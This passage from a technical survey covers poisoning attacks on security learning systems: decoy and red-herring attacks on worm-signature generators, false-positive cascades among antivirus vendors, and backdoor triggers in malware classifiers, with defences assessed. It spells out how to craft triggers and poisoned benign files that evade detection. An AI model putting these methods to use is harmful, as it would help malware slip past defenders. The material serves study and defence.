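In the paper's experiments, it took two decoys per worm flow, or 67 per cent noise, to defeat all three of Polygraph's signatures in most runs, though an attacker can send two decoys as easily as one. With one decoy, or 50 per cent noise, at least one signature still worked in 56 per cent of the runs in the first set and 80 per cent in the second. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that 50 per cent noise can prevent Polygraph from generating useful signatures most of the time. The sets were also small, with 45 and 20 runs.

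Perdisci and colleagues considered two simple repairs. A filter could ignore strings common in legitimate traffic, but they had found around 300 candidate strings in 5,000 requests, and some of these might be part of a useful signature. The filter could also let each byte count towards only one token, which would stop overlapping fragments from multiplying the score. An attacker could then use several different strings, though this would probably cause fewer false positives. They thought the real solution was a classifier that kept decoy flows out of the pool.

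### Allergy attacks

Chung and Mok showed in 2006 that an attacker can exploit a signature generator even without a worm. In their allergy attack, the attacker causes the generator to produce a signature that matches harmless traffic, and the network's own filter then blocks that traffic.

*Paper 4* (2007), a blog summary of the research, gives two reasons why systems that generate worm signatures can be misled. Many of them use one method to detect an attack and another to create the signature. They also ignore the attack's context, such as the steps that led up to it.

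Autograph has both weaknesses, because it derives signatures from whatever a scanning machine sends. If a machine scans and then repeatedly requests a shop's order page, the most obvious string those requests share is the page's address. A signature containing that address would block the shop's customers. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this is a causative, targeted availability attack.

An innocuous pool offers some protection, because a generator can discard any signature that matches too much of it. This protects popular pages but not necessarily rarely visited ones. Even with a limit of 0.001 per cent, the generator could accept a signature for a page that accounts for fewer than one request in 100,000. A page that went online last week wouldn't appear in a pool of month-old traffic. Old traffic is recommended because it makes the innocuous pool harder to poison, but it also makes allergy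 attacks on new pages easier.

### Hamsa and LISABETH

Li and colleagues designed Hamsa to be faster than Polygraph and harder to mislead. They proved that finding the best signature in a noisy pool is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also constructed an example in which Polygraph's clustering fails with just 1 per cent noise. The pool contains 297 worm flows in three variants, and three harmless flows that each resemble a different variant. Polygraph merges each variant with the harmless flow it resembles and so loses the tokens common to all the worms.

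Hamsa doesn't use clustering. It first picks the token that occurs in the most suspicious flows, considering only tokens that are rare enough in normal traffic. It then adds tokens in the same way and, according to Newsome and colleagues, stops once the signature causes few enough false positives. In one test, Hamsa produced a signature within six seconds from 500 suspicious flows, a fifth of them noise, and 100 megabytes of normal traffic already loaded into memory.

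Hamsa picks up few decoys because it stops early. With 400 decoys, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, its signature missed 5 per cent of new worm copies, whereas Polygraph's missed 70 per cent. A 5 per cent miss rate implies that Hamsa's signature contained about ten decoys, compared with 242 in Polygraph's.

Li and colleagues also proved upper limits on Hamsa's errors, assuming that every worm flow contains a fixed set of necessary tokens and that these are sufficiently unusual in normal traffic. The limit on missed worms becomes weaker as the amount of noise grows. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that the limit covers the worm samples already in the suspicious pool, but not necessarily those that the worm sends later. Red herrings exploit this gap. If the attacker can also inject noise, each noise flow can force Hamsa through up to one more round of learning.

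*LISABETH* (2007), by Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues, described an attack that made Hamsa miss a worm entirely. Their simulated worm put 20 fixed decoy tokens in all its flows and also sent decoy flows that contained these tokens but not the exploit. This made the decoy tokens more common in the suspicious pool than the tokens the worm needed, so Hamsa chose them first. The resulting signature consisted entirely of decoy tokens, and the worm could evade it by no longer using them. Hamsa also discarded the flows that the signature covered, which left no samples for learning a better one. Cavallaro and colleagues ran the attack on their own implementation of Hamsa.

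Their replacement, LISABETH, keeps every combination of tokens that covers enough of the suspicious pool and causes few enough false positives, instead of settling on the most common token. It may therefore produce several signatures for one worm. Under the attack, some of these contained only decoys, but at least one contained only tokens that the worm needed, so it also matched later copies. In the tests, LISABETH's signatures blocked 0.095 per cent of legitimate traffic on average.

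Those tests used artificial worms and web traffic from one laboratory. Cavallaro and colleagues also proposed limiting how many flows from any one address enter the pool, but tested LISABETH without this filter. Their published algorithm seems to make allergy attacks easier too. It accepts any signature that matches less than 1.875 per cent of innocuous traffic, and sets no limit on how much traffic the signatures may block together. An attacker could use 20 decoy tokens that each occur in 1 per cent of legitimate requests, and LISABETH might turn each into a signature. The researchers suggest a whitelist for unwanted signatures, which someone would have to compile.

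All these systems also assume that an exploit must contain certain bytes. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues showed in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (2007) that this assumption, which Polygraph and Hamsa share, doesn't hold for some flaws. An attack may depend on leaving something out of a request, which a list of tokens that a flow must contain can't express.

### Limits for any learner of byte patterns

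Hamsa fixed weaknesses in Polygraph, and LISABETH then fixed a weakness in Hamsa. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) asked whether further fixes could eventually produce an algorithm that worked. They proved that, under common assumptions, any algorithm that learns signatures by extracting byte patterns must make at least a certain number of mistakes when an adversary supplies the samples.

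Suppose, for example, that a worm needs three tokens, and the attacker hides each of them in a group of 16 that look equally plausible. There are 16³, or 4,096, possible signatures. The attacker sends a flow that contains all the tokens of two groups but only half of the third. If the learner's current signature blocks the flow, the attacker makes sure that the necessary token is in the other half, so the learner has blocked a harmless flow. If the signature lets the flow through, the attacker makes sure that the necessary token is in the half that was sent, so the learner has missed a worm. Either way, the learner's mistake rules out only half of the remaining candidates in that group.

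The attacker can do this four times per group, for 12 mistakes in total. The worm doesn't have to change halfway through. If the learner follows fixed rules, an attacker who knows them can work out in advance which three tokens will lead to all 12 mistakes.

Twelve is the minimum in this example, even for the best possible learner. A learner designed to avoid false positives can do much worse. If it requires every token that all the samples so far have in common, as a conjunction does, the worm can leave out the 45 unnecessary tokens one at a time and get past it 45 times. The learner can reduce misses by dropping doubtful tokens sooner, but then it risks blocking legitimate traffic.

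In 2006, Newsome and colleagues hoped that algorithms with a proven upper limit on their mistakes, such as Winnow, might solve the problem. Such an algorithm would eventually find the right signature, but it would make at least the minimum number of mistakes first. More complex signatures don't solve the problem either. Venkataraman and colleagues state in their slides that their results for conjunctions imply results for signatures such as regular expressions, which describe patterns of text.

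### Watching the exploit run

The argument depends on the learner being unable to tell necessary tokens from decoys. It can't do this from the bytes alone, but it can if it runs the vulnerable software and monitors its execution. TaintCheck, for instance, traces network data through a running program and detects when this data changes which instructions run next. It can then identify the part of the request that caused the change. It ignores decoy tokens because they don't affect whether the exploit succeeds.

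If the system uses this technique only to choose which flows enter the suspicious pool, it keeps out decoy flows and harmless requests, which prevents noise injection and allergy attacks. It doesn't prevent red herrings, because these are in real worm flows. To stop those, the system also has to base the signature on the parts of the request that made the exploit work. Such a signature can describe more than tokens. For example, it may block any request in which a certain field is long enough to overflow the server's memory.

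The main drawback of this kind of monitoring is that, according to Newsome and colleagues, it slows a server down significantly, so an operator can't use it on all traffic. It can still examine a few flows and supply signatures to faster filters. But the monitoring machine must run the software that the worm attacks, whereas Polygraph needs only a copy of the traffic passing through a network gateway.

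The machine also has to receive the worm early enough. Li and colleagues considered this unlikely, because only a few copies are active at the start of an outbreak and a gateway handles far more traffic than any single machine. Perdisci and colleagues also objected that these techniques were largely limited to worms that attack applications and didn't work well against those that attack the operating system. They recommended combining several sensors on machines and networks.

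Newsome and colleagues nevertheless thought that signatures from observed exploits were likely to cause fewer errors of both kinds than signatures from byte patterns alone. They based this judgement on how the techniques work, since *Paragraph* doesn't test an execution-based signature generator against its attacks.

### Whether anyone used these systems

According to Newsome and colleagues, no automatic generator of worm signatures was in wide use in 2006, and they thought this was why worm authors didn't yet vary their code much. The evidence for these attacks therefore comes from simulations and prototypes, not real outbreaks. In 2013, Kaur and Singh compared Hamsa with seven other generators in *Automatic Attack Signature Generation Systems*, which suggests that no single design had become standard.

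Snort and Bro, two well-known network filters, could already use Polygraph's token-subsequence signatures in 2005, but people mostly kept writing signatures for such filters by hand. Automatic updates, firewalls that are on by default and randomised memory addresses have made it harder for worms to spread through a single flaw.

A signature written by hand can describe the software flaw that worms exploit instead of a particular worm. Shield, an earlier system that filters traffic on the protected machine, uses such signatures. Because writing them doesn't require samples of a worm, they can be ready before any worm exists, and red herrings can't mislead the people who write them.

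## Wrong labels in shared malware collections

An expert can write a signature for one software flaw by hand, but there are too many malicious files for experts to examine each one. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kaspersky alone was detecting an average of 360,000 malicious files a day at the end of 2020. Antivirus companies therefore automate most of the work and share the results. They swap samples, license each other's detection engines, and use VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have a file scanned by many companies' engines at once. VirusTotal passes suspicious files and the verdicts on them to security companies.

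These verdicts also serve as labels for machine learning. According to Ling and colleagues, researchers usually look a file up on VirusTotal and get verdicts from nearly 70 engines. Because the engines often disagree, researchers either adopt the verdict of one engine they trust or count votes. Counting votes works well if the engines make their mistakes independently, but not if they copy each other.

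Suppose a company labels a training file as malicious once four antivirus engines have flagged it. Engine A wrongly flags a harmless accounting program, and the makers of engines B and C copy the verdict. Engine D then flags the program too, because it flags anything that three others have flagged. The program now has four flags and enters the training set as malware, although only A's maker has analysed it.

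If each engine wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean files, independently of the others, these four would all be wrong about one clean file in 100 million. With copying, they are all wrong whenever A is, which is for one clean file in 100. Correcting the original mistake may not help. If E has copied the verdict by the time A withdraws it, the program still has four votes against it, all from companies that have not examined it.

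A model trained on this label may learn to treat a harmless feature of the program, such as the compiler that produced it, as evidence of malware. It may then block other programs with the same feature.

### Kaspersky's ten harmless files

Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy each other's verdicts. Computer magazines ordered tests on huge collections of files, and the testers could verify only some of the files. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* explains that testers classified the rest by their source and by how many scanners flagged them. A product that correctly passed a clean file could therefore score worse than products that wrongly flagged it.

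A German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

In January 2010, Kaspersky presented a larger version of the test to journalists in Moscow. It had created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, products from up to 14 other companies flagged all ten files that had fake detections.

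Securelist doesn't give the results for the other ten files, which could have shown how many false verdicts would have occurred without copying. It concedes that some of the verdicts probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules that flag a file because it looks suspicious.

The antivirus company ESET, whose own product had flagged none of the files, criticised the test. According to ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten. At least one had flagged them all, but as "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. ESET also mentioned a report that at least two products had later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. It wondered whether Kaspersky's fake detections had led companies to distrust that compiler, which would mean that the false labels were also affecting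 files nobody had labelled.

Kaspersky's Russian rival Dr.Web ran a similar test without issuing a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and a week later half of all the products did.

ESET and Kaspersky soon settled most of their differences. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, an expert from each company agreed that false positives can spread from one vendor to another and distort product tests. They didn't blame VirusTotal, whose operator had never endorsed using it to verify samples. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* said no vendor was immune to the problem.

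### Doctored files at Microsoft

Kaspersky could start a cascade because it controlled its own verdicts. An outsider can instead submit files that cause other companies' engines to flag them wrongly.

On 6 March 2013, someone fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to detect malware. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three legitimate programs: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. Microsoft employees Jia and Batchelder (2013) reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

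The fragments made the doctored files look malicious. Microsoft's system then generated signatures from the clean code in these files, so the signatures also matched the original programs. This resembles the allergy attack on worm-signature generators.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports about 300 doctored clean files between 6 March and 12 April. From the end of April, it reports about 2,000 junk files, which almost caused another false positive. Many companies passed these files on and issued signatures for them. One of Microsoft's partners blocked a clean file after copying a signature. Two of the doctored files appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

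This is better evidence of real poisoning than Google's report of false "not spam" votes, because the victim described the damage and gave dates and numbers. However, the failure was in automatic classification and signature writing, and Microsoft didn't report that the files had damaged a statistical model.

Other companies had similar trouble. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, wrote that his company had received several dozen altered copies of legitimate programs, including the Steam games client, and stored them as malicious. When the developers released updates in November 2012, his company's products blocked the new versions because they were too similar to the altered copies. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for about four years. Avast found doctored network drivers in many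 language versions.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees blamed the company for some of these attacks. They said it had secretly induced false positives in products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. By their account, researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how to fool rivals' engines, and the company anonymously sent doctored copies of common programs to VirusTotal. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against firms he thought were copying his software. Reuters later described emails from 2009, attributed to him, that expressed a growing desire to hit AVG with false positives.

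Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the accusations, stating that it had never conducted a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives, and called such actions unethical, dishonest and illegal. It said the 2010 test was a one-time experiment with 20 harmless files, which it had made public and given to the media. Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations complete nonsense and pointed out that his own company had been among the victims in 2012. The company said that the emails might not be legitimate, that they came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda, and that Reuters was taking supposed statements out of context.

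Neither side's account establishes who made the doctored files. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident at Microsoft. The emails, if genuine, would show only a motive, and Kaspersky's losses in 2012 don't identify the attacker.

Antivirus companies had discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, the participants considered whether the attacker was another antivirus vendor or a powerful malicious group adjusting its malware to avoid detection. They reached no conclusion. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky's, doubted the former employees' claim.

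Batchelder had told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit. He told Reuters that it didn't matter who it was, because the whole industry had built its systems on trust and needed to fix that.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists another case in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The case involves ransomware, malware that typically encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to restore them. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the discovery to researchers at the security company McAfee.

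Someone submitted many samples of one ransomware family within a short time. *VirusTotal Poisoning*, an early description of the case, reports that the samples had the same text strings and compile time, and that their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar. Someone had apparently used a program to rewrite one sample's code into many variants. Several antivirus companies classified the variants as members of the family, although according to MITRE most of the variants wouldn't run.

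MITRE also states that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. This is an inference, because the researchers observed the uploads and the verdicts, but MITRE gives no measurement of any model before and after the uploads.

A broken copy of a ransomware program is harmless, but grouping it with its family is arguably correct. The effect on a model is also unclear. A model trained on hundreds of such copies might learn to recognise traces of the rewriting program instead of the ransomware, and so flag harmless files with the same traces. It might also get better at recognising altered versions that do run.

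### Poisoning malware clusters

Companies also sort malware without using verdicts. They run each file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does, and a clustering program groups files that behave alike. Analysts can then study whole families instead of single files, which greatly reduces their work.

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack on Malheur, an open-source program that clusters malware by its behaviour. The simulated attacker submits malware that keeps its original behaviour but also performs extra actions chosen to confuse the clustering.

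The attack targets single-linkage clustering. Like Polygraph's clustering, this method merges groups step by step, but it always picks the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. In practice, it stops when the remaining gaps exceed a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and two malware families are 1.5 apart, so they stay separate. A new file halfway between them is 0.75 from each, so the method merges the file and both families into one group. A single file can do this however large the families are.

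Biggio and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the groups before and after the attack:

d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

Y is a table with a row for each file and a column for each group, containing a 1 where the file belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Y′ is the same table after the attack, without rows for the attacker's files. Multiplying Y or Y′ by its transpose gives a table of all pairs of files, with a 1 for each pair in the same group. The distance d is the square root of the number of entries that differ between the two tables of pairs. If the families in the example have 100 files each, merging them puts 10,000 new pairs in the same group. Each pair occurs twice in the table, so d is √20,000, or about 141.

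The attacker tries to make d as large as possible with a limited number of files. In the experiments, the clustering could be completely subverted when the attacker's files made up 3 per cent of the collection. In a collection of 10,000, that is about 300 files, roughly as many as Microsoft counted in the first wave of 2013. An analyst who looked at a few files from a merged group could easily miss that it contained a new family.

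This result describes a worst case, because the simulated attacker knew the whole collection, the features, the algorithm and its settings. Malheur's features are public, but an outsider would normally have to guess what a company's collection contains from public samples. A real attacker must also produce working programs that behave as the calculation requires, and can't remove the actions the malware needs.

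Large collections are harder to poison because the attacker has to supply more files. Kaspersky detected about 360,000 files a day in 2020, and 3 per cent of that would be 10,800 files a day. In *Being Single Has Benefits*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) estimated that a fully successful attack with correctly labelled backdoor files would take a few million uploads.

### Checking other companies' verdicts

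The simplest way to avoid counting copied votes is to use one trusted engine, but then all of that engine's mistakes become training labels. Ling and colleagues mention Kaspersky as an example of an engine researchers trust this way. Anyone who relied on it in January 2010 would have labelled the ten harmless files as malware.

Another option is to give less weight to engines that tend to follow others. In the example of the accounting program, engines A to E would together count as little more than one vote. This requires a long record of which engine flagged what and when. Even then, two companies that independently recognise a new trojan within an hour may look as if one had copied the other.

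Microsoft changed its rules so that a file no longer gained "credit" from other companies' detections, according to Batchelder and Jia. They also wanted companies to attest to the origin of samples they shared. For doctored clean files, Microsoft switched to narrow signatures that don't match the original program. These are safer but more likely to miss the next variant of a real threat.

A company can also delay training on verdicts to give vendors time to correct them. ESET notes that a VirusTotal report is a snapshot, and that a vendor may withdraw a wrong verdict after an analyst examines the file. But waiting helps only if someone examines the file, and false verdicts can increase in the meantime. In Dr.Web's test, the number of products that flagged the clean files grew over the following week, and the German magazine's file received more than 20 false verdicts over several months.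 Waiting also keeps the newest malware out of the training set; at 360,000 files a day, a 30-day delay would hold back 10.8 million files.

ESET's answer to copied mistakes was validation, which means having someone check whether a file is really malicious. It acknowledged that laboratories already received tens of thousands of samples a day in 2010 and had to automate as much as possible. If an analyst needed five minutes per file, 360,000 files would take 30,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 3,750 people. Analysts can therefore review only a selection, such as files that the engines label differently or programs that many customers use.

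Sharov recommended testing detections against a large collection of known clean files before releasing them. This protects common programs better than rare ones, because no company can collect every clean file. Kurt Wismer, commenting on the KrebsOnSecurity article, disagreed that every company should check everything itself. He argued that cooperating companies divide the labour, and that a respected competitor's verdicts are the least likely to be wrong.

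Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies trusted each other's verdicts less and spent more on checking. AVG's former technology chief said the bad samples stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its engine, and that the last wave arrived in early 2013. Microsoft was still finding new junk files that October, so the filters may have protected AVG without discouraging whoever was sending the files.

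## Hidden triggers in malware classifiers

The doctored files that someone sent to Microsoft in 2013 caused false positives, which customers could see and Microsoft corrected within hours. An attacker who wants to get malware past a classifier needs an error that nobody notices, and can create one by planting a backdoor. The attacker puts a chosen pattern, the trigger, into harmless programs and submits them to the shared collections. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless, and a model trained on them may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a program is harmless. The attacker then puts the same pattern into malware.

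### How correct labels create a backdoor

Suppose a simple classifier learns from 100,000 harmless and 100,000 malicious files. It gives each pattern of features the score

ln (share of malicious files with the pattern / share of harmless files with the pattern)

The classifier then adds up the scores of all the patterns in a file and blocks the file if the total is above zero. Two unusual header settings occur together in two harmless files and two malicious ones, so this combination scores 0. The attacker contributes 1,000 harmless programs that have both settings. The combination then occurs in 1,002 of 101,000 harmless files but still in only 2 of 100,000 malicious ones, and its score falls to −6.2. If the other patterns in a piece of malware add up to +5, the classifier blocks it. If the attacker adds the two settings, the total falls to −1.2 and the malware passes.

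The same 1,000 programs would hardly affect a common pattern. If a pattern occurred in 20,000 files of each class, its score would fall only from 0 to −0.04. Real classifiers use more complicated rules, but decision trees and neural networks can also learn to rely on a combination of patterns that are uninformative individually.

Normal tests don't reveal the damage. If the operator tests the model on another 200,000 files, half of them malicious, about two of the malicious files will have the combination by chance. If the model misjudges both, its measured accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points. If the test files come from the same source as the training files, they will include some of the attacker's programs, but those are harmless and the model classifies them correctly. The operator would see the damage only by testing the model on malware that carries the trigger, which only the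 attacker knows.

### The experiments on Windows programs

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested how well backdoor poisoning works on realistic models. Their attacker can submit harmless files but can't influence the labels, and always knows which features the victim's model uses. In the worst case for the defender, the attacker also knows the model and its training data, and can give any feature any value that occurs in the harmless training files.

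The models used 2,351 features, so the attacker needs to know which ones matter most. The researchers found out with SHAP, a method for explaining the output of a model. SHAP splits the verdict on a file into one contribution φ per feature:

log-odds that the file is malicious = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₂₃₅₁

Here φ₀ is a baseline. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much it influences the verdicts, whatever the type of model.

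Severi and colleagues built two kinds of trigger from this information. The first combines influential features with values that are rare, or that the model doesn't strongly associate with either class. Each value occurs in some real file, but no real file combines more than the first few. The model has little training data on such files, so a small number of poisoned ones can determine how it classifies files with the trigger. The second kind copies a combination that already occurs in hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs. These poisoned files look much more like ordinary ones, but they have less effect because the training data already contains many similar files.

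The data came from EMBER, a public collection of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. The labelled training set contained 300,000 harmless files and 300,000 malicious files that at least 40 antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged. The researchers attacked LightGBM, a model that adds up the scores of 100 small decision trees, and a neural network. They tested only malware that the clean model had caught, so the detection rate started at 100 per cent. The table shows how much of this malware the poisoned models still caught once it carried a trigger of the first kind.

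| Poisoned files (share of training set) | Trees, 8 features | Trees, 16 features | Network, 16 features | Network, 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 10% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 3% | 0.02% | 37% | 2% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 0.04% | 0.01% | 54% | 3% |

Accuracy on ordinary test files changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The network was harder to fool with a small trigger. With 16 features, adding more poisoned files weakened the attack on it, which the paper doesn't explain.

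The attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's model. A 16-feature trigger designed on the neural network cut the decision trees' detection rate by about 82 percentage points when 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who had only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one who had all of it.

### From a list of features to a working program

All these results come from editing lists of numerical features. Altering a real program is harder because, as Ling and colleagues explain, the file must still have a valid format and run, and malware must still do its damage. Many edited feature lists don't correspond to any such file.

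Most EMBER features are hard to control because they count items, such as text strings, that a hash function has sorted into a fixed number of groups. Severi and colleagues found only 35 features they could edit directly, and only 17 of those were independent of the others. They wrote a program that changes these 17 in Windows files.

The restriction weakened the attack considerably. In the runs used to test defences, with 1 per cent poison, the trees still caught 56 to 59 per cent of malware with the first kind of trigger and 83 per cent with the second. The paper calls the loss slight, although triggers with 16 freely chosen features had reduced detection almost to zero. Doubling the poison to 2 per cent made up for most of the loss on the trees. A weaker attacker, who had a fifth of the data and designed the trigger on a different model, reduced detection by only about 11 percentage points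 with 1 per cent poison and 40 points with 4 per cent.

The researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs in a sandbox to check whether the altered files still worked. They could add the trigger designed for the trees to 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still looked harmless. ESET's and Norton's scanners didn't flag any of the altered harmless files either, so the labels would probably have stayed correct. Of the 100 malicious programs, 47 could be altered with this trigger and still behaved maliciously, as did 44 with the trigger for the network. The sandbox had also missed 7 of the 100 malicious programs before they were altered, so a few of the apparent failures may have been working malware.

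These losses matter less to an attacker than they may seem, because the attacker can discard any harmless program that can't carry the trigger and write new malware that can.

Severi and colleagues repeated the attack on two other file types, with 30-feature triggers of the second kind. On a collection of 10,000 PDF documents, a classifier with 1.5 per cent poison in its training data caught 21 per cent of the malicious documents carrying the trigger. With less poison, the results varied widely between runs. For Android apps, they changed only the manifest, which lists the hardware and permissions an app needs, and removed nothing from it. With 2 per cent poison, the classifier caught 43 per cent of the malware carrying the trigger.

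### Removing the poisoned files

The same study tested three ways to find the poisoned files and remove them before training. Each looks for a different trace of the attack:

- Clustering (HDBSCAN) looks for dense groups of similar files, since all the poisoned files share the trigger.
- Spectral signatures looks for the direction in which the harmless files vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it.
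- Isolation Forest looks for files that are easy to separate from all the others.

Severi and colleagues gave the defender a considerable advantage by assuming that the defender knew the attacker would use influential features, and so could search only the 32 most important. The training set contained 6,000 poisoned files, with triggers made from the 17 editable features. In each cell, the first number is for the trees and the second for the neural network.

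| Trigger | Defence | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Triggered malware caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Clustering | 3,825 / 3,075 | 102,251 / 137,597 | 74% / 35% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 / 906 | 45,000 / 45,000 | 71% / 64% |
| Rare values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 / 6,000 | 11,184 / 14,512 | 99% / 100% |
| Weakly associated values | Clustering | 3,372 / 2,499 | 93,430 / 125,460 | 71% / 59% |
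| Weakly associated values | Spectral signatures | 961 / 906 | 44,999 / 45,000 | 67% / 86% |
| Weakly associated values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 / 6,000 | 11,480 / 15,362 | 99% / 100% |
| Copied combination | Clustering | 1,607 / 1,610 | 115,282 / 120,401 | 84% / 90% |
| Copied combination | Spectral signatures | 328 / 904 | 45,000 / 45,000 | 79% / 97% |
| Copied combination | Isolation Forest | 204 / 175 | 8,927 / 13,289 | 84% / 80% |

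Clustering discarded between 31 and 46 per cent of the harmless training files and missed at least a third of the poisoned ones. The spectral signatures method removed about 45,000 harmless files every time, because the researchers had set it to discard 15 per cent, and missed more than four-fifths of the poisoned ones.

Isolation Forest found every poisoned file with the first kind of trigger, but it also wrongly flagged 4 to 5 per cent of the harmless files. This result depended on the defender knowing in advance which features to search. When Isolation Forest searched all the features, it found only about 1 per cent of the poisoned Windows files. In similar tests it found none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5 per cent of the poisoned PDFs.

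None of the three defences removed even 30 per cent of the files with a copied combination. But these triggers were the least useful to the attacker, since the poisoned models caught 83 to 85 per cent of the malware carrying them before any cleaning. In some cases the model caught slightly less malware after cleaning. The trees' detection rate, for example, fell from 83 to 79 per cent with spectral signatures, which may reflect chance differences between training runs.

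### Protecting one family or one file

A backdoor that protects all malware gives a defender many chances to discover it. Shapira and colleagues compared two ways to protect less.

In the first, the attacker uses no trigger and poisons the model so that it stops recognising a whole malware family. With 1 per cent poison, the trees' detection of the targeted family fell from 95 to 47 per cent on average. With 8 per cent poison, it fell to between 14 and 27 per cent, depending on the model and on whether the family had been in the training data. By then, overall accuracy had also dropped below 90 per cent.

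Operators can detect such an attack easily by testing each family separately. Shapira and colleagues kept 20 samples of each of 234 families and raised an alarm if the detection rate for any family fell by more than 20 percentage points after retraining. This caught about 99 per cent of the attacks. The paper's figures for false alarms are inconsistent, but none is above 1 per cent.

The second attack protects only files that carry a trigger made of inert additions that any Windows program can contain. Other members of the same family remain detectable, so the family check shows nothing unusual. To make the attack more efficient, the researchers poisoned the harmless programs most similar to the malware they wanted to protect. They tested it on 100 samples from each of the 234 families. The table shows the average share of the training set they had to poison.

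| Triggered malware that the model still caught | Poison needed, trees | Poison needed, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points even at the highest levels of poison. The abstract says this attack reduced detection from 99.23 per cent to 0. But the body of the paper gives 99.23 per cent as the success rate of the family check against the other attack, not as a detection rate for malware. The results do show the fall to zero, but it required far more poison than Severi and colleagues had used. In a training set of 600,000 files, 7.5 per cent is 45,000 files.

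Shapira and colleagues also tried three ways to detect the second attack. They first lowered the alarm threshold of the family check. They then tried an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless files and so should reconstruct triggered malware badly. Finally, they flagged files about which the classifier was unusually uncertain.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
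|---|---|---|
| Family check, alarm at a 5-point fall | 73–79% | 70–78% |
| Family check, alarm at a 20-point fall | about 0.1% or less | less than 0.1% |
| Autoencoder, strict threshold | 16% | 1% |
| Autoencoder, looser threshold | 21% | 13% |
| Uncertainty, strict threshold | 8% | 5% |
| Uncertainty, looser threshold | 57% | 20% |

A scanner that flags one harmless file in five is useless on an ordinary computer. Uncertainty might still help a company choose files for analysts to examine, but Shapira and colleagues concluded that none of these detectors was reliable.

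### Jigsaw Puzzle

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a backdoor attack designed to evade defences that inspect the finished model. The researchers reasoned that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. Their attack, which they tested on Android apps, searches for a trigger that works only in combination with features common to one author's malware. The model should still recognise another author's malware as malicious, even if it carries the same trigger.

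To find such a trigger, the attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's model, then alternates between improving the trigger and improving the stand-in. A trigger scores well if it gets the attacker's own malware classified as harmless, leaves the verdicts on other malware and harmless apps unchanged, and uses few features. The attacker then adds the trigger to randomly chosen harmless apps. In the experiment, an app counted as harmless only if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it.

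The dataset contained 134,759 harmless apps and 14,775 malicious ones. The researchers used two-thirds of them for training and poisoned 0.1 per cent of that training set, or about 100 apps. They tried to protect ten malware families from detection, one at a time. Between 74 and 98 per cent of a family's detectable samples passed as harmless once they carried the trigger. The F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.923 and 0.928 on ordinary test apps, compared with 0.926 for the clean model.

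The triggers were less selective than intended. Depending on the family, between 9 and 66 per cent of other authors' malware also passed if it carried the trigger. This share was highest for families whose common features also occurred in a lot of other malware.

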